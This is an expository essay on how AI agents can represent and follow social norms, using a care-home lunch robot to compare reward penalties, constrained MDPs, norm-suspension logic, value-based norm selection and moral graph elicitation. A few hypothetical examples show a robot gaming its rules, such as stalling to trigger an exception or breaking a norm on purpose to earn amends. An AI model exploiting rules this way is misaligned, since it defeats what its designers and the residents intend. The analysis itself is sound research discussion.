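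A utility function can include the penalty k for each violation, since the robot's score is a weighted sum of minutes and violations, but it generally can't give the norm strict priority, with minutes only breaking ties. Even with k at 1,000, the robot will accept an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of a violation to save more than a minute.

Skalse and Abate also show that, apart from a few trivial cases, a utility function cannot express the aim of making the worst-off person as well off as possible. Suppose two residents like the window table and the robot can seat only one of them there each day. Who should have it today depends on who had it before, so the robot again needs to remember past seatings.

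Keeping the scores separate helps with some tasks. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markov rewards together can always characterise a set of deterministic policies. Two are enough for the corridors if γ is 1. The first gives +1 for keeping left in the first corridor and −1 for keeping left in the second, and the other reverses the signs. The two policies that keep to the same side in both corridors total 0 on each reward, while the two that switch sides total −1 on one of them. Requiring both totals to be at least 0 rules out both policies that switch. But a robot that tosses a coin in each corridor also averages 0 on both rewards, and it switches sides half the time.

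Some instructions concern what the robot could do, whether or not it does it. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks, and give the example of an instruction to always be able to return to the start. Suppose the storeroom door in Home A opens from both sides, but the one in Home B locks behind anyone who enters. A reward function for Home B can penalise entering the storeroom, and one for Home A can omit that penalty, but neither function suits the other home. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward function can express any modal task in one known environment, but that no single function works in every environment if the task really depends on what is possible there.

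Abel and colleagues similarly show that a task can be expressible by a reward function in each of several environments even when no single reward function expresses it in all of them. They conclude that a designer may need to know precisely which environment the agent will be in, which the lunch robot's makers don't. Adding "this door locks" to the state would solve the storeroom problem, but the makers would have had to anticipate that locks mattered.

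### Acting against one's own preferences

Sen had made a different complaint in "Rational Fools" (1977) that would remain even if a function produced every choice correctly. He distinguished sympathy from commitment. Sympathy means that another person's suffering makes you feel worse, so helping her also helps you. You act from commitment when you do something even though you expect another available act to leave you better off.

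He illustrated the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large one. When the first boy protests, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has no reason to complain, since he got the one he would have chosen. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, he has lost nothing. His anger suggests that he would have taken it because he thought he should, although he wanted the large one.

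If an economist defines preference as whatever a person chooses, nobody can act against their preferences. On that definition the boy prefers the small apple, and his anger makes no sense. Sen objected that a single ranking then has to represent a person's welfare, his idea of what he should do and his actual choices, which may all differ. He suggested also ranking the possible preference rankings, so that the model can describe someone who wishes he had preferences other than those he acts on.

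It isn't obvious what commitment would mean for a robot, whose reward function needn't represent its own welfare. But the motive behind a choice still affects behavior in new situations. Three residents of Home B might all let the eldest go first at lunch for different reasons. One enjoys seeing her eat, another fears being frowned at, and the third thinks the eldest should go first in this home. A designer could write a utility function for each resident, with a term for the eldest's pleasure in the first, sanctions in the second and norm violations in the third. All three functions would fit the residents' behavior at ordinary lunches equally well.

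The first resident might go ahead of the eldest if she has no appetite one day, and the second might do so if nobody is looking. The third waits in both cases, perhaps without weighing the delay. Edelman and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in someone who puts career before relationships. The person's preference ordering is the same whether the cause is ambition or social pressure.

The corridor proof and the modal tasks are about expressive power, because no reward function over the given states is suitable. The last apple is a problem of expression only until someone adds the missing feature. The utility function still doesn't explain why that feature matters, and Sen's point about commitment was about explanation from the start. A designer can ignore explanation while every case resembles the training data. But if the eldest waves the third resident ahead, whether the third resident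 may go depends on whether the custom lets the eldest give up her place, and a count of past violations doesn't settle that.

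## Norms as rules and constraints

Sen's dinner guest first ruled out the options she didn't permit herself and then chose the best of the rest. An engineer can design the lunch robot the same way, having it minimise only the time it takes, with the serving order as a constraint. In principle, nobody then has to decide how many minutes saved would justify slighting the eldest resident.

### A budget for violations

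The standard tool for this in reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process. It describes the environment as a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of what happens next. It also keeps two running totals, one of rewards and one of violations. The designer looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[r₁ + … + r_T] subject to E[v₁ + … + v_T] ≤ d

where v_t is 1 if the robot breaks the norm at step t and 0 otherwise, and d is the number of violations the designer will accept on average. In Home A, breaking the order cuts lunch from 14 minutes to 10, so if d is 0.1 per lunch, the best policy breaks the order at one lunch in ten and averages 13.6 minutes.

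This is closer to a penalty than it looks. The usual way to solve such a problem is through its Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = E[Σ r_t] − λ·(E[Σ v_t] − d)

which charges the robot λ for each expected violation above the limit. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that for some λ the best penalised score equals the best constrained score, provided that some policy meets every limit with room to spare. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that a constrained problem is fundamentally no harder than an ordinary one, because one need only find the right λ and then train on the reward with that penalty.

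The right λ is the number of minutes a violation saves, which is also what the penalty weight k had to exceed (4 in Home A on an ordinary day). A limit on expected violations therefore amounts to a penalty weight that the algorithm recomputes for each environment. That helps a company whose robots work in homes it has never seen, because a manager can understand "one lunch in ten" more easily than a penalty in minutes.

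Finding λ still doesn't determine how often the robot should break the serving order. When λ is exactly 4, both orders in Home A have the same penalised score, and so does every mixture of them, so the score gives no reason to prefer breaking the order at one lunch in ten. If λ is slightly higher, the robot never breaks the order, and if it is slightly lower, the robot always does. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) attributes difficulties of this kind to a mismatch between the set of policies that solve the constrained problem and the set that maximise the Lagrangian.

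The robot can also choose when to use its permitted violations. If boxes block the aisle on one day in twenty and d is 0.05, it breaks the order on exactly those days, which the residents may well want. If d is 0.1, it breaks the order on some ordinary days too, because it gains nothing by staying under the limit. The limit doesn't stop it from slighting the same resident every time, either.

A designer can also ban individual actions by removing them from the options available in each state. The robot then maximises its objective over the remaining actions, so it keeps the order whether doing so adds 4 minutes or 400. Unlike a penalty weight, the ban does not have to be adjusted for each home.

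Bans suit actions that are certain to break the norm. If pushing the trolley through a doorway has a one-in-a-thousand chance of bumping somebody, a ban on every action that might bump somebody will stop the robot from leaving the kitchen. Two bans can also together rule out every available action. Suppose Home B's robot may not serve anyone before the eldest, and may not keep a diabetic resident waiting for more than ten minutes. If the eldest is late for lunch, the robot will soon be unable to obey both bans.

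### Suspending one norm to keep another

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, worked out a method for such conflicts. They write each norm in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("at every step from now on"), F ("at some later step") and U ("until") to ordinary logic. Home B's rule would be

¬served(others) U served(eldest)

meaning that nobody else gets a plate until the eldest has one. Each norm also has a weight w, which represents its importance.

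Software then converts each formula into an automaton that, much like a reward machine, stores only the history needed to tell whether the formula can still be satisfied. Combining the automaton with the environment gives a larger decision process, in which one can calculate the policy most likely to satisfy the formula. But when norms conflict, every policy may have zero probability of satisfying them all, so the calculation gives no basis for choosing between policies.

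Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore let the robot suspend norms. At each step it chooses an action and also decides, for each norm, whether to keep it or suspend it. If it suspends a norm, that norm's automaton stays where it was, as though the step had not happened, and the robot incurs a cost of w. The violation cost of a whole course of action is

Σ γᵗ · (total weight of the norms suspended at step t)

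with the discount factor γ set at 0.99 in their tests.

The algorithm first finds the regions of the enlarged process where the robot can stay forever while satisfying every automaton. It then calculates the course of action that reaches one of these regions and stays there with the lowest expected violation cost. After each real step, the robot reviews its history and decides again which norms to treat as suspended.

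This produces a list of allowed actions for each state, from which a separate algorithm can choose the fastest. The weights settle conflicts between norms before that algorithm considers speed. The lunch robot would thus put norms strictly ahead of speed, a priority that a weighted sum of minutes and violations generally can't express.

They tested the method on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a person. Its norms were to keep the rooms clean (weight 1), not to talk to people who are speaking (5), not to get damaged (200), and not to injure people or let them be injured (40,000). In one scenario, vacuuming a puddle would damage the robot, but the puddle evaporates in three steps. The penalty is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801, or about 2.97, for waiting and 200 for vacuuming, so the robot waits.

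In another scenario, there is broken glass on the floor, and at each time step the person has a one-in-eight chance of changing rooms and stepping on it. Leaving the glass for a single time step carries an expected penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up despite the damage.

In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone. The call has a 0.8 probability of still going on when the robot arrives, so the interruption has an expected cost of 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. Leaving the glass on the floor forever costs a further 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, for a total of 103.96. This is less than the 200 for vacuuming, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

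That last decision depends on the discount factor. If γ were 0.995, the penalty for leaving the glass for ever would be 200, the total would be about 204, and the robot would vacuum instead. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting the wrongness of future violations is debatable.

The method also slows down quickly as norms are added. Four norms give 16 combinations of keeping and suspending at each step, and twenty norms give more than a million. The robot needs to know the environment's probabilities exactly, and someone has to supply the formulas and weights. Four scenarios in two simulated rooms show that the method can give sensible answers, but they don't show how well it would work in a care home.

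Other researchers have combined logical norms with reinforcement learning, in which a robot can learn from experience how its environment behaves. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses a program called a normative supervisor to identify actions that don't comply with the norms. The supervisor first translates the norms into defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations and permissions whose rules can have exceptions.

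Normative restraining bolts leave forbidden actions available but penalize them. As AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) explains, they can handle conditional duties and exceptions, but designers have to tune the penalties by trial and error and retrain the agent whenever a norm changes. The best policy is also not guaranteed to minimize violations. A newer version, ordered normative restraining bolts, aims to overcome these limitations by treating each norm as a separate objective. Retraining would be especially awkward for the lunch robot, which would need it each time it moved between the homes.

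An agent with explicit norms can also cite them when people question its behaviour. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* argues that such an agent can justify its choice even when norms conflict. An agent that has only learned which actions to take has no representation of the conflict, so it can't give a genuine explanation of its choice.

### Bollards and ambulances

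Designers sometimes make it impossible to violate a norm, which researchers call regimentation. *Norms and Value Based Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Modgil, 2017) gives the example of bollards that keep vehicles out of a park. Engineers can prove that no vehicle will get in, as long as their model covers everything that happens. But if someone in the park has a heart attack, the bollards that were meant to keep people safe also keep out the ambulance.

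Bench-Capon and Modgil therefore argue that an agent in the real world must be able to break a norm for good reason. They add that a rule nobody can break may not be a norm, since it works more like a rule of a game. Making violations possible but punishing them may not help the ambulance, because the threat of punishment also discourages justified violations. In their view, the agent needs to know which values its norms serve and how those values rank, so it can decide whether and how to break a norm.

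Their main example is the British rule of driving on the left. A parked car blocks a driver's lane, another car is approaching in the other lane, and both drivers could stop in time. A driver who keeps to the rule must stop or hit the parked car. Moving into the other lane risks a head-on collision unless the approaching driver stops, and mounting the pavement endangers pedestrians. Most drivers would obey the rule and wait. If nobody is approaching, though, the driver can pass in the other lane at no risk to anyone. This is better than waiting or mounting the pavement, so the driver should break the rule by changing lanes.

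Bench-Capon and Modgil accept that regimentation can work in a closed system that is simple enough to model completely. Regimentation also makes sense for some rules in a care home, even though a care home is not such a system. A robot that can break a rule for a good reason can also break it for a bad one, or because it has misread the situation, and few people would want to take that risk with the medicine cabinet. But a hatch that released plates only in order of age would be a mistake, since serving someone out of turn does little harm and a diabetic resident may urgently need her lunch.

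Rules with exceptions raise another problem, because a robot may be able to cause the exception. Suppose Home B's rule applies only while the eldest is in the dining room. If the robot is slow to fetch her from the lounge, it can serve everyone else first without breaking the rule. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) proposes a measure that counts non-compliance with a norm when the agent itself is responsible for the exception. The measure makes an allowance for agents that were already pursuing a goal by a route that minimised violations and on which they could expect to comply. This allowance would not cover the slow robot if fetching her promptly was the better route to serving lunch.

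### What the robot owes after a violation

Suppose the robot has skipped a resident of Home A by mistake, and the residents expect it to serve her next. Philosophers call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that arises only when someone has failed in another duty. Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that such duties are hard to express in logic. In his example, a man ought to go and help his neighbours, and if he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. In fact, he doesn't go. Each statement is reasonable, but in a standard logic of obligation they can together imply both that he ought to tell them and that he ought not to.

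Regimentation leaves no room for such duties, because its designer assumes that the violation never happens. A single temporal formula such as "never skip anyone" has a different weakness. Once the robot has skipped somebody, the formula is false whatever it does next, so serving her immediately is no better than serving her last. Kasenberg and Scheutz's method avoids this, because a suspended norm resumes at the next step. The designer can also add a separate norm for the repair:

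G( skipped(x) → (¬served(others) U served(x)) )

In words, whenever the robot has skipped someone, nobody else gets a plate until that person has one.

If the designer uses penalties instead, rewarding the robot for making amends can lead it to break the norm deliberately. Suppose each out-of-order lunch in Home A loses the robot 7 points, and making amends takes an extra minute but earns back 5 points. Serving whoever is nearest and then making amends scores −10 − 1 − 7 + 5 = −13, while serving by arrival scores −14, so the robot will break the order and make amends every day. If the designer instead deducts another 3 points for failing to make amends, breaking the order scores −18 with amends and −20 without. The robot then serves by arrival, but makes amends if it has skipped someone by mistake.

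### Rules that belong to a setting

All these rules also need to specify where they apply. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out at length in *Privacy in Context* (2010), does this for norms about personal information. The theory describes any flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the condition under which it is shared, such as confidentiality or consent. Whether the flow is appropriate depends on the norms of the setting where it occurs.

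Suppose a nurse tells the robot that a resident is diabetic so that it can bring the resident the right meal. Another resident asks why she ate first, and the robot tells him. The information and the person it concerns are the same, but the sender and recipient are different, and the robot isn't sharing the information for the nurse's purpose. A rule such as "medical information is private" wouldn't distinguish between the two cases, because it would also have prevented the nurse from telling the robot.

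The setting matters even when all five details are the same. In Home B, the serving order shows everyone who is older than whom, so residents may not mind if the robot mentions it. But residents of Home A may have told only the office their ages.

From the five details, a designer knows what the robot must keep track of, which was a large part of the difficulty with the last slice of cake, but doesn't yet know what the norm is. Six roles, ten types of information and four conditions give 6³ × 10 × 4 = 8,640 possible flows, and each home could permit or forbid any of them.

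The same details are useful for testing an AI assistant. For instance, a tester can change only the recipient and check whether the assistant still discloses the information. The test also has to include disclosures the assistant ought to make, because an assistant that never revealed anything would otherwise get a perfect score.

### Choosing norms by the values they serve

The methods described so far take the norms as given, but a designer may have to choose between candidates. Serramia and colleagues choose norms by how praiseworthy acts are. For each value, they use one rating for doing an act, α⁺(a), and another for not doing it, α⁻(a). A norm that requires the act promotes the value by (α⁺(a) − α⁻(a))/2. A prohibition gets the same score with the opposite sign, and a permission gets a fraction of the requirement's score. The software weights each score by the importance of the value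 and finds the set of norms with the highest total, excluding sets that contain contradictory or redundant norms.

They illustrate this with answers to the 2017 European Values Study, a large survey, and ask whether a policy-maker should permit or prohibit adoption by same-sex couples and divorce. The two values are religion, weighted by the share of respondents who called it important in their lives, and permissiveness, weighted by the share who didn't. They then use each group's answers to represent how acceptable the acts are under that group's value.

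| Country | Weight of religion | Adoption, judged by religion | Adoption, judged by permissiveness | Score for permitting adoption | Score for permitting divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Albania | 0.72 | −0.64 | −0.58 | −0.62 | −0.29 |
| Czech Republic | 0.22 | −0.09 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

The method permits both acts in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibits both in Albania. The weights could have changed only one of these six decisions, Czech adoption, which would reverse if religion had a weight above about 0.57. In Sweden and Albania, both groups lean the same way on both acts, so it makes no difference which value matters more. Most of the variation comes from how people in each country judge the acts, and Serramia and colleagues stress that a society's interpretation of its values matters as well as its ranking of them.

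The method selects norms that a policy-maker might introduce, which may differ from the social norms people already follow. If most residents of Home B valued punctuality above deference, the method might choose a norm of serving people in order of arrival, even though everyone there still expects the eldest to eat first.

Adding up scores can also favour norms that do nothing for the most important values but help a little with others. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar call these mediocre norms in *Value-aligned AI*. Suppose a home ranks dignity, punctuality and quiet in that order, with weights of 4, 2 and 1. A norm that fully promotes only dignity scores 4. Three norms that each fully promote only punctuality score 6 together, so they replace the dignity norm if they are incompatible with it.

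Their qualitative version avoids this by never turning the ranking into numbers. The decision-maker states only which values each norm promotes. The method then ranks norms by the most important values they promote, and ranks sets of norms by their best members. The single dignity norm therefore outranks any number of punctuality norms. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar prefer this version, partly because people find labels easier to supply than numbers, but it can rank a norm that does very little for dignity above several that do a great deal for punctuality and quiet. They suggest using labels for different degrees of promotion, which would help, but a strict ranking of values still allows no trade-offs.

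### The letter and the spirit

A robot can follow the right norm in a way that still frustrates the people around it. Arnold and Scheutz (2023), in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, describe a shopper who takes twelve enormous crates to a till for 12 items or fewer, and a man who is told to stop interrupting a discussion and then refuses to speak when someone later invites him to. They also cite a real case in Pittsburgh, where a delivery robot stopped in a dropped kerb at a crossing and blocked a person in a wheelchair.

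Arnold and Scheutz use "the spirit of a norm" to mean what matters most about upholding it when circumstances change. They doubt that adding clauses to a rule can capture this. People in a supermarket queue should leave when the fire alarm goes off, and drivers shouldn't wait forever at a broken red light, but no list of such exceptions is ever complete.

They are at least as critical of learning norms from behaviour, partly because the absence of an act doesn't show that people forbid it. For example, a robot that has never seen anyone push a pedestrian out of the path of a lorry may not do so when it should. They also doubt that human judgements, whether 100 or 1,000, could teach a machine the spirit of "wait for your turn". That is an empirical question, and the answer may have changed since 2023.

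Arnold and Scheutz want to keep norms explicit because people need to be able to question and correct them. They propose that a robot should learn to recognise the kind of situation it is in, then which norms apply there, and then which consistent subset of those norms to follow. It should look for the most efficient action only after that. They describe everything before this final step as an open research problem.

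Defeasible logic is a partial answer because its rules allow exceptions, but it still needs a source for those exceptions. Bench-Capon and Modgil point out that the rule that birds fly fails for penguins, injured birds and birds with their feet in concrete, and that one can always think of another case. Arnold and Scheutz suggest a formula for giving directions that applies only in "normal" contexts. This keeps the formula short, but the robot still has to recognise which contexts are normal.

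Alternatively, the designer can tell the robot the rule's purpose. If the eldest resident of Home B waves her neighbour ahead, a robot that knows the order is meant to honour her can infer that insisting on it might embarrass her instead. But the residents may disagree about the purpose, and some may think the order matters whatever she wants. The robot could also ask her, or the designer could state the rule in plain language and have a language model interpret it.

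Literal rules do have the advantage that people can predict how a robot will follow them. A robot that interprets the spirit of the rules is easier to talk out of following them, and Arnold and Scheutz warn that people can offer excuses in bad faith. For example, a resident of Home B who tells the robot that the eldest won't mind him going first may be passing on her wishes, or he may be making an excuse because he is hungry.

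## Thick accounts of acting on a norm

A robot that knows why Home B serves its eldest resident first can use that knowledge when the rule gives no clear answer. Thick accounts of action are attempts to describe such knowledge by adding roles, special kinds of reason or social meanings to a utility function's ranking of options. In some situations these additions would make the lunch robot behave differently from one that maximises a score, but in others they would only change the explanation of the same behaviour.

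### Roles, excluded reasons and social meanings

The political scientists James March and Johan Olsen hold that people often decide by working out what is appropriate for them, rather than by comparing consequences. They call this the logic of appropriateness. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, summarise it as three questions: What kind of situation is this? What kind of person am I? What does a person like me do in a situation like this?

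The lunch robot would answer that this is lunch in Home B, that it is the server, and that servers here start with the eldest. On an ordinary day, a maximiser also serves the eldest first if its penalty weight k is above 6 minutes, so only the explanation differs. But when boxes block the aisle in Home A, a maximiser with k at 7 abandons the arrival order because that saves 15 minutes. A robot that follows its role has to know whether servers in Home A would treat a blocked aisle as a different kind of situation, because the number of minutes saved doesn't determine what it should do.

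The second question also applies to the last slice of cake, which the robot may bring to the table only if it counts as a member of staff. But if the home has never had a robot, people there may have no settled view of what a robot is or does.

In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), the philosopher Joseph Raz described exclusionary reasons, which remove other reasons from consideration instead of outweighing them. In one of his examples, Colin has promised his wife to consider only their son's interests when deciding about the boy's education. Paying for a private school would stop Colin from quitting his job to write a book. That is still a reason against the school, and perhaps a strong one, but the promise is a reason not to act on it. Raz held that a norm combines an ordinary reason for doing something with an exclusionary reason for disregarding some of the reasons against it.

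Suppose Home B's rule excludes convenience and ordinary hunger as reasons for breaking it, but not urgent medical need. Serving whoever is nearest would save 6 minutes and please a hungry man by the hatch, which the robot's formula values at 2 minutes. With k at 7, a maximiser would break the rule because the two benefits together are worth 8, though neither would be enough alone. A robot that follows the exclusion counts neither benefit, so they can't add up to a reason for breaking the rule. The diabetic resident's need isn't excluded, so the robot weighs it against the reason to honour the eldest, and probably serves the diabetic resident first. A ban on serving out of order would have prevented that, because it rules out the action whatever the reason.

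A designer could reproduce all these choices with a penalty of 1,000 for breaking the order and a bonus of 2,000 for meeting an urgent medical need. The two robots differ when they face a consideration the designer didn't score, such as a resident's wish to eat with a visitor who has a train to catch. The maximiser ignores the request because its objective has no term for it. A robot that uses exclusionary reasons must work out whether the rule excludes considerations of this sort, and Raz's general account doesn't specify what this particular rule excludes.

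Constitutive rules give actions their social meanings. The philosopher John Searle distinguished these from rules that regulate something people could do anyway. Speed limits regulate driving, which people could do without them, but nobody could checkmate anyone without the rules of chess. A constitutive rule has the form "X counts as Y in context C". In Edelman and colleagues' examples, applauding a performance counts as showing appreciation, and bowing in greeting counts as showing respect, where people have those customs. They object that preference-based models lose this meaning because they either treat following such a rule as rewarding in itself or explain it by some further benefit.

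In Home B, giving the eldest the first plate counts as honouring her. A robot that treated the plate as a means of honouring her might look for a quicker one, such as complimenting her over its loudspeaker while it serves whoever is nearest. That would save 6 minutes but slight her. In Home A, giving her the first plate would not honour her, and it would take someone else's turn.

The meaning of the first plate also matters when the eldest is ill in bed. Serving the others without her doesn't count as a violation in the dining room, so a count of violations there gives the robot no reason to do anything for her. But if the robot represents what the first plate means, it has a reason to take a tray to her room before serving the others, or at least to ask the staff whether she would expect that. The maximiser would make the same choice if its designer had thought of this case and added a term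 for trays.

### Choosing by completing a pattern

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, turn the logic of appropriateness into a computational model of human decisions and then apply the theory to AI. Each person in the model has a memory and a network that works like a large language model. Whenever something happens, the person also builds a new global workspace, which brings together what they perceive and any related memories but doesn't itself store anything. The network then answers questions about this material, such as March and Olsen's first two, and adds the answers. Finally, it produces an action by continuing the text:

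a_t ~ p(· | z_t)

Here z_t is everything in the workspace at time t, p gives the probability of each possible continuation, and the action a_t is a sample from those continuations. The formula has no term for reward or utility.

In their example, Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she probably eats the banana. She does the same if she remembers that eating apples is forbidden, but that memory will also affect what she does in many other situations involving apples.

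Norms that people can put into words, such as "eldest first", are explicit. Others, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, are implicit, because no wording would satisfy everyone who follows them, even though people largely agree on what breaks them. The network can learn such patterns from examples, and over time it can absorb what it repeatedly retrieves from memory, so that the knowledge affects behaviour without being recalled. The lunch robot could learn Home B's serving order from one sentence, but it would probably need examples to learn how near its trolley may come to somebody's chair.

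People also follow conventions because of the weight of precedent. Leibo and colleagues define this with a thought experiment in which someone edits a person's memories. If every remembered "hello" became "duck duck duck", a person sensitive to convention would start greeting people that way. The fuller definition counts only memories from a matching context. A robot that has served a thousand lunches in Home A and one in Home B therefore depends heavily on how it classifies the situation. Precedent favours arrival order by a thousand to one if the robot classifies the situation as "lunch in a care home", but if it chooses "lunch in Home B", only the one correct precedent counts.

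The theory also uses behaviour to explain preferences, which reverses the usual order in economics. Leibo and colleagues argue that most preferences result from social influence. A person who remembers many happy hours of Mongolian folk music, and few of electronic dance music, concludes that she is someone who prefers folk music and chooses accordingly. They quote the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who thought that people approve of monogamy more because they live monogamously than the other way round.

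If that is right, the Home B staff's preference for a serving order partly reflects which one they are used to. Asking them would help the robot fit in, but a developer couldn't treat their answer as independent evidence that the custom is good.

Different influences can also give the same person conflicting preferences. Someone choosing a holiday might prefer the beach to the mountains for her health, the mountains to a foreign city for adventure, and the city to the beach for what she would learn. No utility function that gives each holiday one number can represent that cycle. In the model, the context usually brings one of these concerns to mind, and she chooses based on it.

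Leibo and colleagues think that their theory and reward-based theories are both general enough to account for everything, and they show how theirs can imitate the other kind. If the text in the workspace begins by stating that the goal is to maximise r, a good enough network will continue it with the action that does so. They prefer their own theory because it is simpler. Both kinds of theory need a network that holds common sense, but the reward-based kind also needs a reward function and extra machinery to explain where preferences come from.

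The argument from simplicity is not decisive. A model that can produce any behaviour, given suitable text, predicts nothing until somebody specifies what is in memory and which questions the network answers. Bicchieri's warning about theorists who may add any term they like to a utility function applies here too. The argument from simplicity is also about explaining human behaviour, and a company that builds robots may care more about being able to check what its robots will do.

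An AI that completes patterns can also reproduce bad ones. Leibo and colleagues stress that appropriate behaviour isn't always good, and cite research showing that women volunteer for thankless tasks more often than men and are asked to do them more often. If the women in Home A usually wipe the tables after lunch, a robot that copies past servers there will hand the cloth to a woman.

### Standards for a role

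Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to meet standards suited to their social roles, and want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate and agree on those standards. They reach this position by rejecting four assumptions they find in much AI research: that people roughly maximise a utility function; that rational agents, including AI systems, should maximise one; that a system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences; and that a system serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

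They object to satisfying one person's preferences because preferences change over time and between contexts, leaving it unclear which ones a general assistant should satisfy. They propose that a general assistant should instead meet the ideal of a good assistant, and that a system with a narrower job should follow criteria specific to its task, context or role. They add that developers who combine many people's preferences often confuse what a person wants all things considered with what that person thinks a particular norm requires.

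If the company asks each of 20 hungry residents in Home A whom the robot should serve first for their own benefit, each may name themselves, producing a 20-way tie. If it asks whom a good server would serve first, all 20 may name whoever arrived first. The company could train a reward model on either set of answers with the same algorithm, so asking people to judge how well a system performs its role is a fairly easy change for a developer to make.

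The standard has to cover the role in a particular setting, though, because the role alone doesn't determine it. The robot is a server in both homes, but the behavior that makes it a good server in Home A would be rude in Home B.

Standards written for people may also fit a machine badly. A waiter with two hands has to serve someone first, but a robot with enough arms could put down every plate in Home B at once. The residents have never had to decide whether that would still honour the eldest. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their paper as a broad critical review and a research agenda, and don't claim a decisive argument for any one of its theses.

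### What counts as a value

Edelman and colleagues propose thick models of value, a family of methods that restrict what can count as a value or norm without choosing which ones people should hold. They compare this to a grammar, which limits how people can build sentences but leaves them free to say what they like. They also criticize writing values as ordinary text, which they think leaves too much to interpretation.

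They set three requirements for such models. A model should distinguish values and norms from fads, addictions and the effects of pressure. It should represent what people hold in common, such as norms and social roles. And it should apply the reasons behind a value to situations that nobody considered when stating the value.

They then group existing ideas into four ways of giving values and norms more structure. One is to restrict their subject or format, for instance by accepting only considerations that people see as part of living well. Honouring an old woman could then qualify, but getting lunch over quickly usually would not, because people want it for the sake of something else.

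Another approach requires a link to real practice. A norm must be accepted by the relevant community, help people cooperate or come from a legitimate process. This would rule out the residents' wearing of cardigans, which is only a habit. It would also rule out a serving order that head office had written down but nobody in the home recognised.

A third approach is to test values and norms for some uncontroversial kind of fitness. The philosopher David Velleman suggested that values are considerations that remain good from many standpoints, and social contract theorists have suggested that norms are rules people can justify to one another. Home B's custom would pass the contract theorists' test if its supporters could justify it to the youngest resident, who eats last.

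The remaining way is to accept a new value or norm only if it demonstrably improves on an old one. If Home B changed its rule to "eldest first, unless someone has an urgent medical need", the new rule would repair an omission in the old one. A utility function can record that residents now prefer the new rule, but not that the old rule left something out.

### Interviews that produce a moral graph

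Moral graph elicitation is the worked example that Edelman and colleagues present most fully. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) reports a trial of it with 500 Americans, a sample representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another came from a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and the third was about what weapons the January 6 rioters had used.

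GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. Klingefjord and colleagues define values as criteria people use in choosing that aren't merely instrumental. When you choose a restaurant for meeting an old friend, whether it is open matters only as a means, but whether you can talk intimately there may reflect a value. So if a participant gave a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 could ask what good thing the rule was meant to protect, when the participant had lived by it, or what someone they admired would pay attention to.

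The result was a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. Some people who began by wanting the chatbot to cite the Bible against abortion ended up with a card about helping the girl find trusted people with more life experience. Participants could edit their cards, and 97 per cent ended up with one. Klingefjord and colleagues then merged duplicates, which left 85 values.

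GPT-4 then wrote short stories in which a person moves from one value to another in a particular context. Each participant read three stories and judged whether the person had become wiser. The person counted as wiser, in a sense taken from the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang, if the new value clarified what really mattered about the old one, or balanced it with something else that mattered, so that the person no longer needed the old value in that context. If a majority agreed, the graph gained an arrow from the old value to the new one, labelled with the context. The finished graph had 100 arrows.

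To find the best values for a context, they used PageRank, the algorithm Google developed for ranking web pages. A value scores highly if arrows lead to it from other high-scoring values. Suppose that in Home A one arrow leads from "keep lunch moving" to "notice who has waited longest", and another leads from there to "notice who finds waiting hardest". A simple count would tie the last two values, since each has one arrow leading to it. With PageRank's usual damping factor of 0.85, the three values score 0.18, 0.34 and 0.47. The last value scores highest because the value it improves on also has an arrow leading to it.

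This can help people with relevant experience influence the result without anyone naming them as experts. In 60 of the interviews about abortion, the participant said she had had an abortion or considered one. The value these participants most often expressed, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more participants gave their judgements, while its rank by direct votes fell slightly. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one topic.

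Participants took a median of 15 minutes, and 89.1 per cent felt afterwards that the process had represented them well. When Klingefjord and colleagues showed them their own value in the graph, between one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, 89 per cent thought its place was fair. The graph contained only one small cycle. Participants also gave more favourable answers than people in two comparison exercises on Pol.is, a website where users vote on each other's statements.

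Much of the participants' agreement may come from the stories. Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write them to make each change seem a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people. Showing other participants an equally persuasive story for the reverse change would test this.

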